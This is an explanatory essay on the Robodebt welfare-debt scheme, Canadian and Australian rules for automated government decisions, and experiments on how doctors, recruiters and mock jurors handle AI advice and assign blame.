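Australian welfare payments depend on what a person earns each fortnight. The tax office often knows only what an employer paid over a longer period, such as a financial year. Robodebt divided that total evenly among the fortnights in the period, a method called *income averaging*.

Suppose a man in Brisbane receives $500 a fortnight in unemployment benefit from July to December and earns nothing. In January he starts a job that pays $2,000 a fortnight and stops claiming. By the end of the financial year in June, he has earned 13 × $2,000 = $26,000. The software divides this by the year's 26 fortnights and treats him as having earned $1,000 in each one.

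Under a simplified version of the benefit rules, he may earn $300 a fortnight and then loses 50 cents of benefit for every further dollar. An income of $1,000 would reduce his benefit by $350. The software calculates that he was overpaid $350 in each of the 13 fortnights when he was unemployed, or $4,550 in all. The department adds a 10 per cent penalty and demands $5,005, although he owes nothing.

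Both records in this example are correct. The debt comes entirely from the assumption that he earned the same amount every fortnight. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission, explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that this assumption is unlikely to be true of people who don't work standard full-time hours. It fits students particularly badly, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

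### Recipients had to disprove the debt

For years, the department had compared its records with the tax office's. It used to treat a discrepancy as a reason to investigate, and its staff reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. A compliance officer checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, required the employer to supply detailed pay records. The department decided whether to claim a debt only after these checks.

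Robodebt was supposed to save money by removing most of this work. The government expected to recover $1.1 billion from 866,857 reviews covering three financial years, which was possible only if software did nearly everything. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 letters a week, equal to the number of files its staff had once reviewed in a year.

Each letter told the recipient to go online and explain the discrepancy. If the recipient did not reply, or could not prove what they had earned, the software averaged the income and the department claimed the debt. Some recipients needed payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had advised keeping them for only six months. Others had moved house and never got the letter. Staff left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online.

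Cooperating could also backfire. If the man in Brisbane logged in and correctly confirmed that he had earned $26,000 that year, the software would use his answer to calculate the false debt.

In a small trial in 2015, only about 40 per cent of people made contact, so the department could expect most debts to be based on averaging. By 27 January 2017 it had claimed debts calculated this way from 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system.

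AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023) quotes the commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating and notifying debts during the online phase. According to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, a whistleblower who had spoken to a journalist alleged that officers were not allowed to check the software's results against evidence people had already supplied.

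Requiring an officer to approve every letter would not have helped much if the officer saw only the averaged figure. The old process protected people mainly because the department had to find evidence of a debt before claiming it.

### Why the legal warnings failed

The department's use of averaging was unlawful because the Social Security Act based entitlement on a person's actual income in each fortnight. Government lawyers had noticed the problem before the scheme began.

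| When | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | In-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging might not fit the legislation | The proposal that reached Cabinet in 2015 did not mention averaging, and falsely stated that the method of assessing income would not change |
| Early 2017 | The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, asked about the scheme's legality | Social Services produced a new opinion supporting averaging and gave a false explanation of the old one |
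| On several occasions | Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt | Human Services obeyed the ruling in each case and carried on averaging everyone else's income |
| August 2018 | The law firm Clayton Utz wrote in draft advice that averaging was not permissible | Neither department had the advice finalised or acted on it |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, reached much the same conclusion | The government abandoned averaging as the sole basis for debts two months later |

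Holmes found that officials were under intense pressure to deliver savings, and that some of them lied to protect the scheme. The division of work between the two departments helped them, because Human Services ran Robodebt while Social Services was responsible for the law, and each could point to the other's assurances. The Ombudsman, working from incomplete information, accepted the department's calculations in an April 2017 report, which ministers then cited as proof that the scheme was lawful.

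The tribunal's rulings should have been the best chance of stopping the scheme, but the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions. When Human Services disagreed with one, it did not appeal to a higher level, and each loss cost it only the debt in that case. The patients suing UnitedHealth accuse the company of avoiding final rulings in a similar way.

The records existed, but a welfare recipient with a debt notice had no realistic way to obtain them. The government eventually gave the Royal Commission more than 958,000 documents, including the 2014 advice.

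### Compensation and the officials

The government stopped claiming debts based solely on averaged tax data on 19 November 2019. It later refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off $1.751 billion in debts. It settled a class action in November 2020, on the day the trial was due to start, and group members received about $112 million in 2022.

The Royal Commission then uncovered evidence that officials had tried to mislead investigators, so the claimants' lawyers appealed against their own settlement and won a much larger one. The Federal Court approved a further $475 million in compensation on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 people had registered, which makes the average payment $3,800. Most should receive a fixed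 sum by March 2027, but those who asked for an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028.

No payment could repair the harm to some families. Rhys Cauzzo and Jarrad Madgwick took their own lives after receiving debt notices, and the judge thanked their mothers for telling the court about their sons.

The consequences for officials were lighter. Holmes referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which at first declined to investigate. The *Inspector’s Report into the National Anti-Corruption Commission’s decision not to investigate referrals* (October 2024) examined that decision. The main concern was how the commissioner had behaved after declaring a conflict of interest over one of the six.

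The National Anti-Corruption Commission opened an investigation in April 2025. Its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* reports that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled Social Services staff who were preparing the Cabinet submission in 2015, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission cleared the other four. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because important admissions they had made to it could not be used as evidence in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence was too weak.

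These findings are about dishonesty, so an official who ran an unlawful scheme carelessly but honestly would not have been corrupt. A separate inquiry under the Public Service Commissioner considered carelessness, and in 2024 it found that 12 current and former officials had broken the public service's code of conduct. Those who had left could no longer be demoted or fined. Taxpayers are paying for the refunds and settlements, which The New Daily puts at more than $2.4 billion. The package of measures that included Robodebt was meant to save $1.7 billion over five years.

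### Australia's promised law

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that Australia consider a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. Under this framework, people would have a clear way to challenge decisions, departments would explain in plain language how they used automation, and independent experts could examine the rules and algorithms. The commission also recommended a body with power to audit automated decisions. The Australian Government accepted the recommendations, some only in principle.

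More than three years later, there is no such law. The Attorney-General's Department counted 46 instances of legislation that already authorised automated decisions, some with detailed safeguards and others with none, in *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024). Its public consultation closed in January 2025. In July 2026 the government put the attorney-general in charge of work on a framework, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*.

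Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill on 7 September 2026 (Kate Chaney MP, *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026*, 2026). It would require departments to tell people when they had used automation, and it would allow human officials to override the software. According to her *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026), the government is unlikely to support the bill because it is preparing its own safeguards and is still consulting on them.

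Some smaller changes have gone ahead. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) tells officials who prepare legislation that a computer system needs express legal authority to make an administrative decision. From 10 December 2026, government agencies and companies covered by the Privacy Act will also have to describe in their privacy policies the kinds of significant decisions they use software for, according to MinterEllison's *OAIC seeks feedback on automated decision making* (2026). These general descriptions may help journalists and welfare groups, but they would not have told the man in Brisbane why he supposedly owed $5,005.

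A requirement for express authority would have prevented Robodebt only if officials had obeyed it. They already had advice that the scheme needed new legislation, and they hid the reason from Cabinet. An auditor with access to the software's rules would have been harder to mislead, so the commission's second recommendation may be the more important. Carney, a legal scholar whose criticism of averaging had influenced one of the tribunal's rulings, argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the structural causes of such schemes.

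### Canada's directive

Canada chose an internal policy, which it could introduce without passing a law. The Treasury Board, a committee of Cabinet ministers that oversees how the government is run, issued the *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* in 2019. Federal departments must follow it when they use software to make or support decisions that affect people's legal rights, privileges or interests. This definition would have covered Robodebt because it includes software that does not use AI. Departments must also follow the directive when an official approves the software's recommendation.

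Before using a system, a department must complete an *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, a long questionnaire about the system's risks and safeguards, and publish the results. It must update the assessment if the system's functions or scope change. The score puts the system at one of four levels.

| Level | Likely effects | Risk score | Who may make the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or no effect, brief and reversible | Up to 25% | Software or a human |
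| II | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | 26–50% | Software or a human |
| III | High, lasting and difficult to reverse | 51–75% | A human only |
| IV | Very high and permanent | 76–100% | A human only |

Departments must generally tell people in advance that software will make all or part of the decision. They must also explain how and why they reached the decision. At Levels III and IV, they must include an explanation with any refusal of a benefit, but at Level II a person may have to ask for one. Departments must also tell people how to challenge a decision, although the directive does not create a new right of appeal. At Level II and above, an expert must review the system. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* allows the department to choose a university researcher, a civil society group, a company or another government institution.

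### Scoring a benefit system

Suppose a Canadian department plans its own version of Robodebt, which would compare unemployment claims with tax records and calculate debts. The real questionnaire has dozens of questions. The invented points below show how the total determines the level.

| Subject | Points | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| The project, including how vulnerable its clients are | 12 | 20 |
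| The system and its algorithm | 6 | 20 |
| The type of decision and its effects | 24 | 35 |
| The data | 14 | 25 |
| **Total** | **56** | **100** |

The algorithm adds few risk points because it is simple division, which is easy to understand. Most of the risk comes from taking money from people on low incomes. A score of 56 per cent puts the system at Level III, so a human must decide whether each person owes a debt.

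The department then answers questions about its safeguards, such as consultation, data checks and privacy protection. If it earns at least 80 per cent of the points for safeguards, the tool takes 15 per cent off the system's risk score. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the final percentage determines which measures the directive requires. Here, the score falls from 56 to 47.6 (56 × 0.85), which moves the system down to Level II, so the software may now make decisions without a human.

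It makes sense to reward a department for good safeguards, but not by letting it drop the most important one, the requirement for a human decision. Any system with an initial score between 51 and about 58 per cent can avoid that requirement this way. The Treasury Board could fix this by using the initial score to decide whether a human must make the decision, and the reduced score for everything else.

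Publishing the assessment would have made Robodebt harder to launch, because welfare groups would probably have recognised income averaging at once. But the department fills in the questionnaire itself, and officials willing to mislead Cabinet might also have left averaging out of a public form. An outside reviewer with access to the software's rules would be a better safeguard.

### Who enforces the directive?

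The directive makes the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme responsible for these duties, unless the head of the department names someone else. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive* (2024), a set of proposed amendments, would require that person to be a senior official. An outsider can therefore work out who should answer, but no independent regulator can fine that official, whereas one can in British banking.

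The Treasury Board and its staff oversee compliance with the directive. They can use any measure the Financial Administration Act allows, from requiring extra reports from a department to disciplining an individual, but no department or official is known to have been punished for a breach. The directive covers only the federal government, while the provinces run most welfare programmes in Canada. By comparison, the EU's AI Act will require public bodies that use high-risk systems to send their rights assessments to a regulator.

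In April 2024 the researcher Joanna Redden published a database of about 300 federal uses of AI. At the time, the government's public register held only 18 impact assessments, though departments have since added more. Not every system needed an assessment. A translation tool, for example, makes no decision about anyone, and the directive did not originally cover systems older than April 2020. The gap therefore does not prove that departments widely disobeyed the directive, but the public cannot tell which of the systems missing from the register should have had an assessment.

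Government officials regularly review the directive. *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, by Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, lists the timing of publication, the quality of explanations and peer review among the problems to address. No review is known to have measured what share of the systems that need an assessment have one. Canada's Auditor General could check this by comparing departments' software contracts with the register, and Parliament would receive the results.

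### What judicial review adds

A person who cannot enforce the directive may still be able to ask a court for *judicial review*, in which a judge examines whether a public body acted lawfully and fairly. The judge can cancel an unlawful decision and order the public body to make a new one, but normally does not decide who should get a benefit.

Judicial review ended Robodebt, although the department avoided a ruling for as long as it could. When a recipient, Madeleine Masterton, brought a case in 2019, the department recalculated her debt as zero to try to end the case. The government conceded a second case, brought by Deanna Amato, after receiving the Solicitor-General's advice, and the Federal Court declared that averaged tax data could not establish a debt. The tribunal had reached the same conclusion for individual recipients, but the court's declaration was public and the department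 could not ignore it.

Automation can make it unclear whether there is a decision to review. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian taxpayer received a computer-generated letter that appeared to cancel the interest on his tax debt if he paid a lump sum. He paid, but the tax office then said it had not cancelled the interest. The court agreed with the tax office by two to one, because no official had gone through the mental process of deciding. The taxpayer was worse off than Moffatt, who could hold Air Canada to its chatbot's mistake. A law on automated decisions could prevent this by treating a system's output as the decision of the department that uses it.

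Canadian judges reviewing a government decision ask whether it is reasonable, and since the Supreme Court's ruling in *Vavilov* (2019) they have paid close attention to the reasons given for it. This can help people challenge decisions that may have relied on undisclosed software. In *Barre v. Canada* (2022), a tribunal had revoked two women's refugee status after border officials matched their photographs with those of other people. The women suspected the officials of using facial recognition software, but the government refused to reveal how it had found the photographs. The Federal Court set the decision aside, partly because the tribunal had accepted this secrecy too readily.

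The same court showed much less interest in the software in *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), in which a man challenged the refusal of a work permit on the ground that immigration staff had used a program called Chinook to process applications. The judge held that any use of AI was irrelevant because a visa officer had made the decision. That reasoning is sound if the officer considered the application independently. But if the officer merely accepted what the software presented, the court needed to know what that was to judge whether the decision was fair.

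## Experiments on human reviewers and on who is blamed

Most laws on human oversight go further than the judge in *Haghshenas* by relying on people who check a program's output to notice its mistakes. To test whether people do, researchers have given professionals good or bad AI advice and compared their decisions.

### Green's review of 41 policies

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021; published in a journal in 2022) examined 41 laws, bills and official documents from around the world. Green found three approaches and thought none worked.

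Some policies, such as Article 22 of the GDPR, restricted decisions made solely by software. An agency could avoid these restrictions by having an employee click to approve each decision. Other policies relied on officials' freedom to depart from the software's advice, but Green cited studies in which people used it badly. American judges, for example, often detained defendants who were recommended for release based on their risk scores, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white ones with the same score. The most demanding policies called for "meaningful" oversight by someone who understands the software, can overrule it and considers all the relevant information. Yet in several experiments, explaining a recommendation made people trust it more even when it was wrong.

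Green's second argument was that these policies legitimise flawed tools. Legislators who believe an official will catch the errors may permit software they would otherwise reject, and when it fails, the blame moves from the agency's leaders to the official. His example was *Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016). The state's Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, as long as they kept their discretion and received a list of concerns about the tool. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed it without the score. Green replied that there is no reason to use a score that may only support a sentence the judge would have chosen anyway.

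He proposed requiring agencies to justify each tool in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and to get public approval before using it.

Green's evidence was mostly about risk scores and older forms of automation, and some of it was positive. Child-protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their tool's errors. He also accepted that algorithmic advice can make people's predictions more accurate, even if they are poor at judging when to ignore it.

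### Recruiters and lenders

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, ran a much larger experiment, described in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025). In it, 528 people in Italy and Germany first did two tasks. In one, they added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. In the other, they received a loan of 100 units, which grew to 300, and decided how much to pay back.

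In the summer of 2023, 1,411 recruitment and banking professionals chose between pairs of these people, 12 times each. The recruiters earned more if the person they hired had done more sums, and the lenders earned more if their borrower had repaid more. One group worked alone, a second had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had advice from a "generic" AI that considered both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the professionals which AI they had, and warned the third group that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

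| Average result of the chosen person | Without AI | With AI advice | If they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units repaid, generic AI | 109.1 | 109.8 | 119.8 |
| Units repaid, fair AI | 109.1 | 107.2 | 114.9 |
| Sums completed, generic AI | 59.1 | 59.9 | 64.8 |
| Sums completed, fair AI | 59.1 | 59.9 | 61.2 |

The professionals did no better with an AI than without one, mainly because they gave it little attention. Even when it rated one candidate two grades above the other, they chose that candidate only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. They followed the fair AI no more often than the generic one. The last column may overstate the AI's performance, because the researchers trained it on the same 528 people and did not keep a separate group for testing.

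The generic AI still affected who got chosen. Without an AI, the professionals slightly favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI. The team's conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, reports that the preference became a bias against women with the generic AI. The longer report is more cautious and finds this reversal mainly among men. The generic AI also made people less likely to choose Italians, and German professionals remained biased against Italians even with the fair AI.

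The researchers concluded that participants had shown *algorithm aversion*, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. This is also a problem for laws that rely on human oversight, because the overseers ignored advice that would have earned them money and still adopted some of the AI's discriminatory bias. They did not rate the fair AI as fairer than the discriminatory one, and those who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely to have followed it, so an employer cannot find out how well its reviewers work by asking them. In follow-up interviews with 13 of them, participants put their company's interests before their own view of fairness.

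Hiring strangers to do sums is very different from a real job interview, and in other experiments people were much more willing to follow a biased machine. At the University of Washington, participants picked three of five candidates, first alone and then with neutral, moderately biased or severely biased recommendations from a simulated AI. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that their choices came to resemble the AI's.

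### Doctors with wrong advice

Medical experiments are useful because researchers can know the right answer. In the summer of 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan each diagnosed six fictitious patients in 75 minutes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half received correct recommendations, while the other half received recommendations in which the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports average scores of 84.9 per cent with correct advice and 73.3 per cent with the errors. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. If it came entirely from the three flawed cases, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower.

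All the doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Using the AI was optional, and about 70 per cent of them did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The result is discouraging for Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which expects overseers to remain aware of automation bias. However, the trial had no group working without AI, so it measures how much worse doctors did with wrong advice than with right advice, and cannot show whether they would have done better alone. In a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did make that comparison, wrong advice pushed accuracy well below what they achieved unaided, according to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*.

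Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied what happens when an AI cites its sources. Forty-six dermatology doctors from 21 countries answered 16 questions each. For each question, they first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer with its citations, judged whether the citations supported it, and could revise their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

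When the doctor was right and the AI was wrong, doctors kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if no citation seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if one did. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not decide at random which answers would have convincing citations, so the questions with convincing ones may simply have been harder. But the result is plausible, and it is troubling for legislators who regard explanations as a safeguard, because a convincing explanation of a wrong answer can persuade the person meant to catch the error. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues with a similar result, in which biased AI recommendations reduced clinicians' accuracy and visual explanations did not restore it.

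Experience only partly protects reviewers from wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older study by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

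### When a reviewer adds errors

A reviewer can also overrule a machine that was right. In an invented example, an AI system decides 1,000 loan applications and gets 5 per cent of them wrong. A reviewer catches 30 per cent of the errors but wrongly reverses 2 per cent of the correct decisions.

The AI makes 50 errors. The reviewer catches 15 of them and misses 35. But she also reverses 19 of the 950 correct decisions, so the bank ends up with 54 errors, four more than if nobody had checked. Just to keep the total at 50, she would have to catch 19 of the AI's errors, or 38 per cent.

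The same reviewer would be useful with a worse AI and harmful with a better one:

| AI's error rate | Errors before review | Caught | Added | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 60 | 16 | 156 |
| 5% | 50 | 15 | 19 | 54 |
| 1% | 10 | 3 | about 20 | about 27 |

In practice, a reviewer would probably overrule a very accurate system less often. The errors she corrects and the errors she adds may also affect different people. If the 15 she corrected were unfair refusals and the 19 she added were loans to people who could not repay, the applicants gained and the bank lost. A company or regulator checking whether human review works should therefore count both kinds of error.

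Research on real teams shows a similar pattern. Wilson and colleagues cite Vaccaro and colleagues' survey of more than a hundred studies, in which people working with an AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. Teams tended to do better than the human alone when the human was the better of the two, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was. But a team that does worse than its AI may still do better than its human would have done alone, as the dermatologists did, so Wilson and colleagues go too far when they infer that improved models might lead to poorer outcomes.

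### What makes checking work better

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists diagnosed lung samples with and without an AI. Accuracy fell with the AI in only 32 observations, or 0.6 per cent, and in 12 of these a pathologist had adopted the AI's error. The percentage is low partly because it counts all the observations, including the many in which the AI was right and could not mislead anyone. The trial shows that assistance from an accurate system did little harm, but not how well the pathologists would have resisted errors from an inaccurate one.

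**Warnings about errors.** Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested warnings as a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two doctors with AI training diagnosed six fictitious patients with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained serious errors in three cases. Half of the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test. For each recommendation, they saw a red, amber or green light and a rating produced by three language models from different families. The doctors who saw the warnings scored 7.6 points higher than the others, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9.

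This is one of the more practical results, because software can provide such a light in every case at little cost. But the three models may make the same mistake as the one they are rating, and a green light would then make the doctor less careful in a case that needed more care.

Time alone is not enough, since the doctors in Pakistan had about twelve minutes for each patient and still accepted many errors. But more time can help. *AI Consilium* describes a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues in which doctors with GPT-4 managed patients' care better than doctors without it, but took longer. If an employer introduces AI to save time, doctors may lose the extra minutes that made it useful.

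**An independent judgment first.** Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, recommends that a judge, for example, record her reasoning before seeing a risk score and then reconcile any difference between the two. The evidence that this improves decisions is mixed. Chanda's dermatologists all answered before seeing the AI's advice, and many still gave up correct answers. In a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, also described in *AI Consilium*, doctors did better with the AI than with conventional resources, whether they saw its opinion before or after giving their own. Recording the first answer is still worthwhile because an auditor can then see how often the AI changed the reviewer's mind and whether the change was an improvement.

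Participants in the Joint Research Centre's study complained that nobody told them whether their decisions had turned out well. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) therefore recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and biases. Without such data, they may learn little from practice. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, in The Parliament Magazine, describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

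According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people also defer more to an AI when its output is harder to verify, as the baker's score was.

### Laboratories and workplaces

These percentages cannot be applied directly to a bank or a hospital. In the trials in Pakistan, half of the cases contained planted errors, and Dratsch's simulated AI was wrong in 12 of its last 40 suggestions. In an office, the software might be wrong once in a hundred cases, and a reviewer who has approved 99 correct results in a row may have stopped checking. Htin uses the term *vigilance decrement* for this decline in attention when a person passively monitors a system that nearly always works, and a trial with six patients in 75 minutes cannot measure it.

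The participants also had no manager to set them a quota, count how often they disagreed with the software, or threaten to dismiss them for it. We can learn little from any experiment on clinical judgment about doctors who, like Cigna's, refuse claims without opening the file. In this respect, these experiments probably overstate how well reviewers perform.

In other respects it may make them look worse. A doctor in a hospital can ask a colleague, order another test or see the patient again next week, so a wrong first diagnosis does not always do harm. She also has more reason to be careful with a real patient than with a fictitious one. Models have improved since these trials, so their own errors may now be rarer and harder to spot, but this does not change how the doctors responded to the planted errors.

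To know how good its own reviewers are, an organisation therefore has to measure them at work. It can slip known errors into their ordinary cases, as the pension firm's manager could with unsuitable recommendations, and check a sample of the decisions that reviewers changed.

### How mock jurors judge a radiologist

A reviewer who disagrees with an AI takes a personal risk, which American researchers have tried to measure. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors. They read about two patients harmed because a radiologist had missed something on a scan, and decided whether the radiologist was liable. The researchers randomly varied whether an AI had also looked at the scan and what it had found.

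In one case, the radiologist missed bleeding in a patient's brain. The jurors' verdicts depended heavily on the AI:

| What the jurors read | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI | just over 56% |
| The AI missed the bleeding too | 50% |
| The AI missed it too, and jurors learned how often it wrongly clears a scan | about 33% |
| The AI found the bleeding | nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake every time. The researchers call the extra blame for contradicting a correct AI an "AI penalty". Michael Bernstein, who led the study, suspects that people think of AI as "magic" and are more sympathetic to the radiologist once they learn that AI makes mistakes.

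Some extra blame is reasonable, since a radiologist given a specific warning has more reason to look again. But it also gives radiologists an incentive to accept the AI's warnings even when they think the warnings are false. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, said in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that the cost of disagreeing is "too high". Patients then have unnecessary scans and tests, which everyone pays for. The legal purpose of a human reviewer is to provide independent judgment, but these jurors were hardest on the radiologist who rejected the AI's warning and turned out to be wrong.

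A second experiment suggests a partial solution. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people acting as jurors read about a similar brain scan in which the AI was right and the radiologist was wrong. When the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 106 of 142 jurors (74.7 per cent) sided with the patient. When the radiologist had read it first without the AI and then again with it, 74 of 140 (52.9 per cent) did. The experiment cannot show whether the difference came from reading the scan twice or from reading it first without the AI. Either way, hospitals have a reason to record the first reading, though a second reading takes up radiologists' time.

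AJMC (2026) points out that the study cannot predict real outcomes, and that nobody knows whether a second reading would also protect a radiologist when the AI misses the problem. Real jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate before they decide, and most malpractice claims settle before reaching a jury. The mock jurors also judged only the radiologist, so the study cannot test Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone, because it doesn't show whether they would have preferred to blame the hospital or the developer.

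Htin gives a real example of how unevenly blame can fall. After the fatal Uber crash in Arizona, the company settled with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide.

### Humanwashing

Wilson and colleagues define *humanwashing* as describing a decision system in flattering language about human involvement while leaving out its uncomfortable defects. They think companies do this much as they advertise products as green without making them much cleaner. They mainly criticize the phrase "human in the loop". The term comes from engineering, where a person in the loop received information from a remote machine and sent back instructions that changed what it did. A loan officer who approves a score sends nothing back to the scoring system, so calling her a human in the loop overstates her control.

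The charge is fair when a company mentions a reviewer but offers no evidence of what the reviewer achieves. It would be unfair to a hospital that has its radiologists read each scan first and measures the results. Wilson and colleagues accept that people and machines can complement each other in a well-designed system, but they want to see evidence of it.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, try to describe well-designed oversight. They agree that oversight fails easily and can make people responsible for harm they lack the power to prevent, but they treat it as something an organisation can design, document and evaluate. They define oversight as effective if it makes harm from the AI system less likely or less severe, so having a reviewer does not by itself show that oversight is effective.

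They also divide the work between several people. With an AI that looks for bleeding in brain scans, a radiologist would correct individual results, a senior radiologist would audit decisions, and a safety officer would watch for a gradual decline in the AI's accuracy, which nobody could see in a single scan. This is more realistic than expecting one tired employee to notice everything. But it is still a framework, and they list many open research questions. The trials described above neither support nor refute it, because they tested reviewers working alone.

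Proposals differ on what a regulator should do in the meantime. Green would not let an agency use an algorithm until the agency had shown that the proposed oversight works. The researchers in The Parliament Magazine want the AI Act to make such tests compulsory. Htin would leave more to the courts, by treating a deployer as negligent if it puts a person in charge of a high-risk system without designing the job around what people can do. Compulsory tests seem best for decisions such as loans and medical refusals, because a lawsuit comes only after the harm and few of the people affected will sue. Regulators could require a deployer to report what share of planted errors its reviewers caught and how many correct results they reversed.

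Some systems give results that no reviewer could check by examining the same data. Htin gives the example of a tool that detects tumours from patterns too subtle for the human eye. A doctor cannot tell from the same image whether the tool is right, however much time and training she has. The hospital would have to confirm the result another way, such as with a biopsy.
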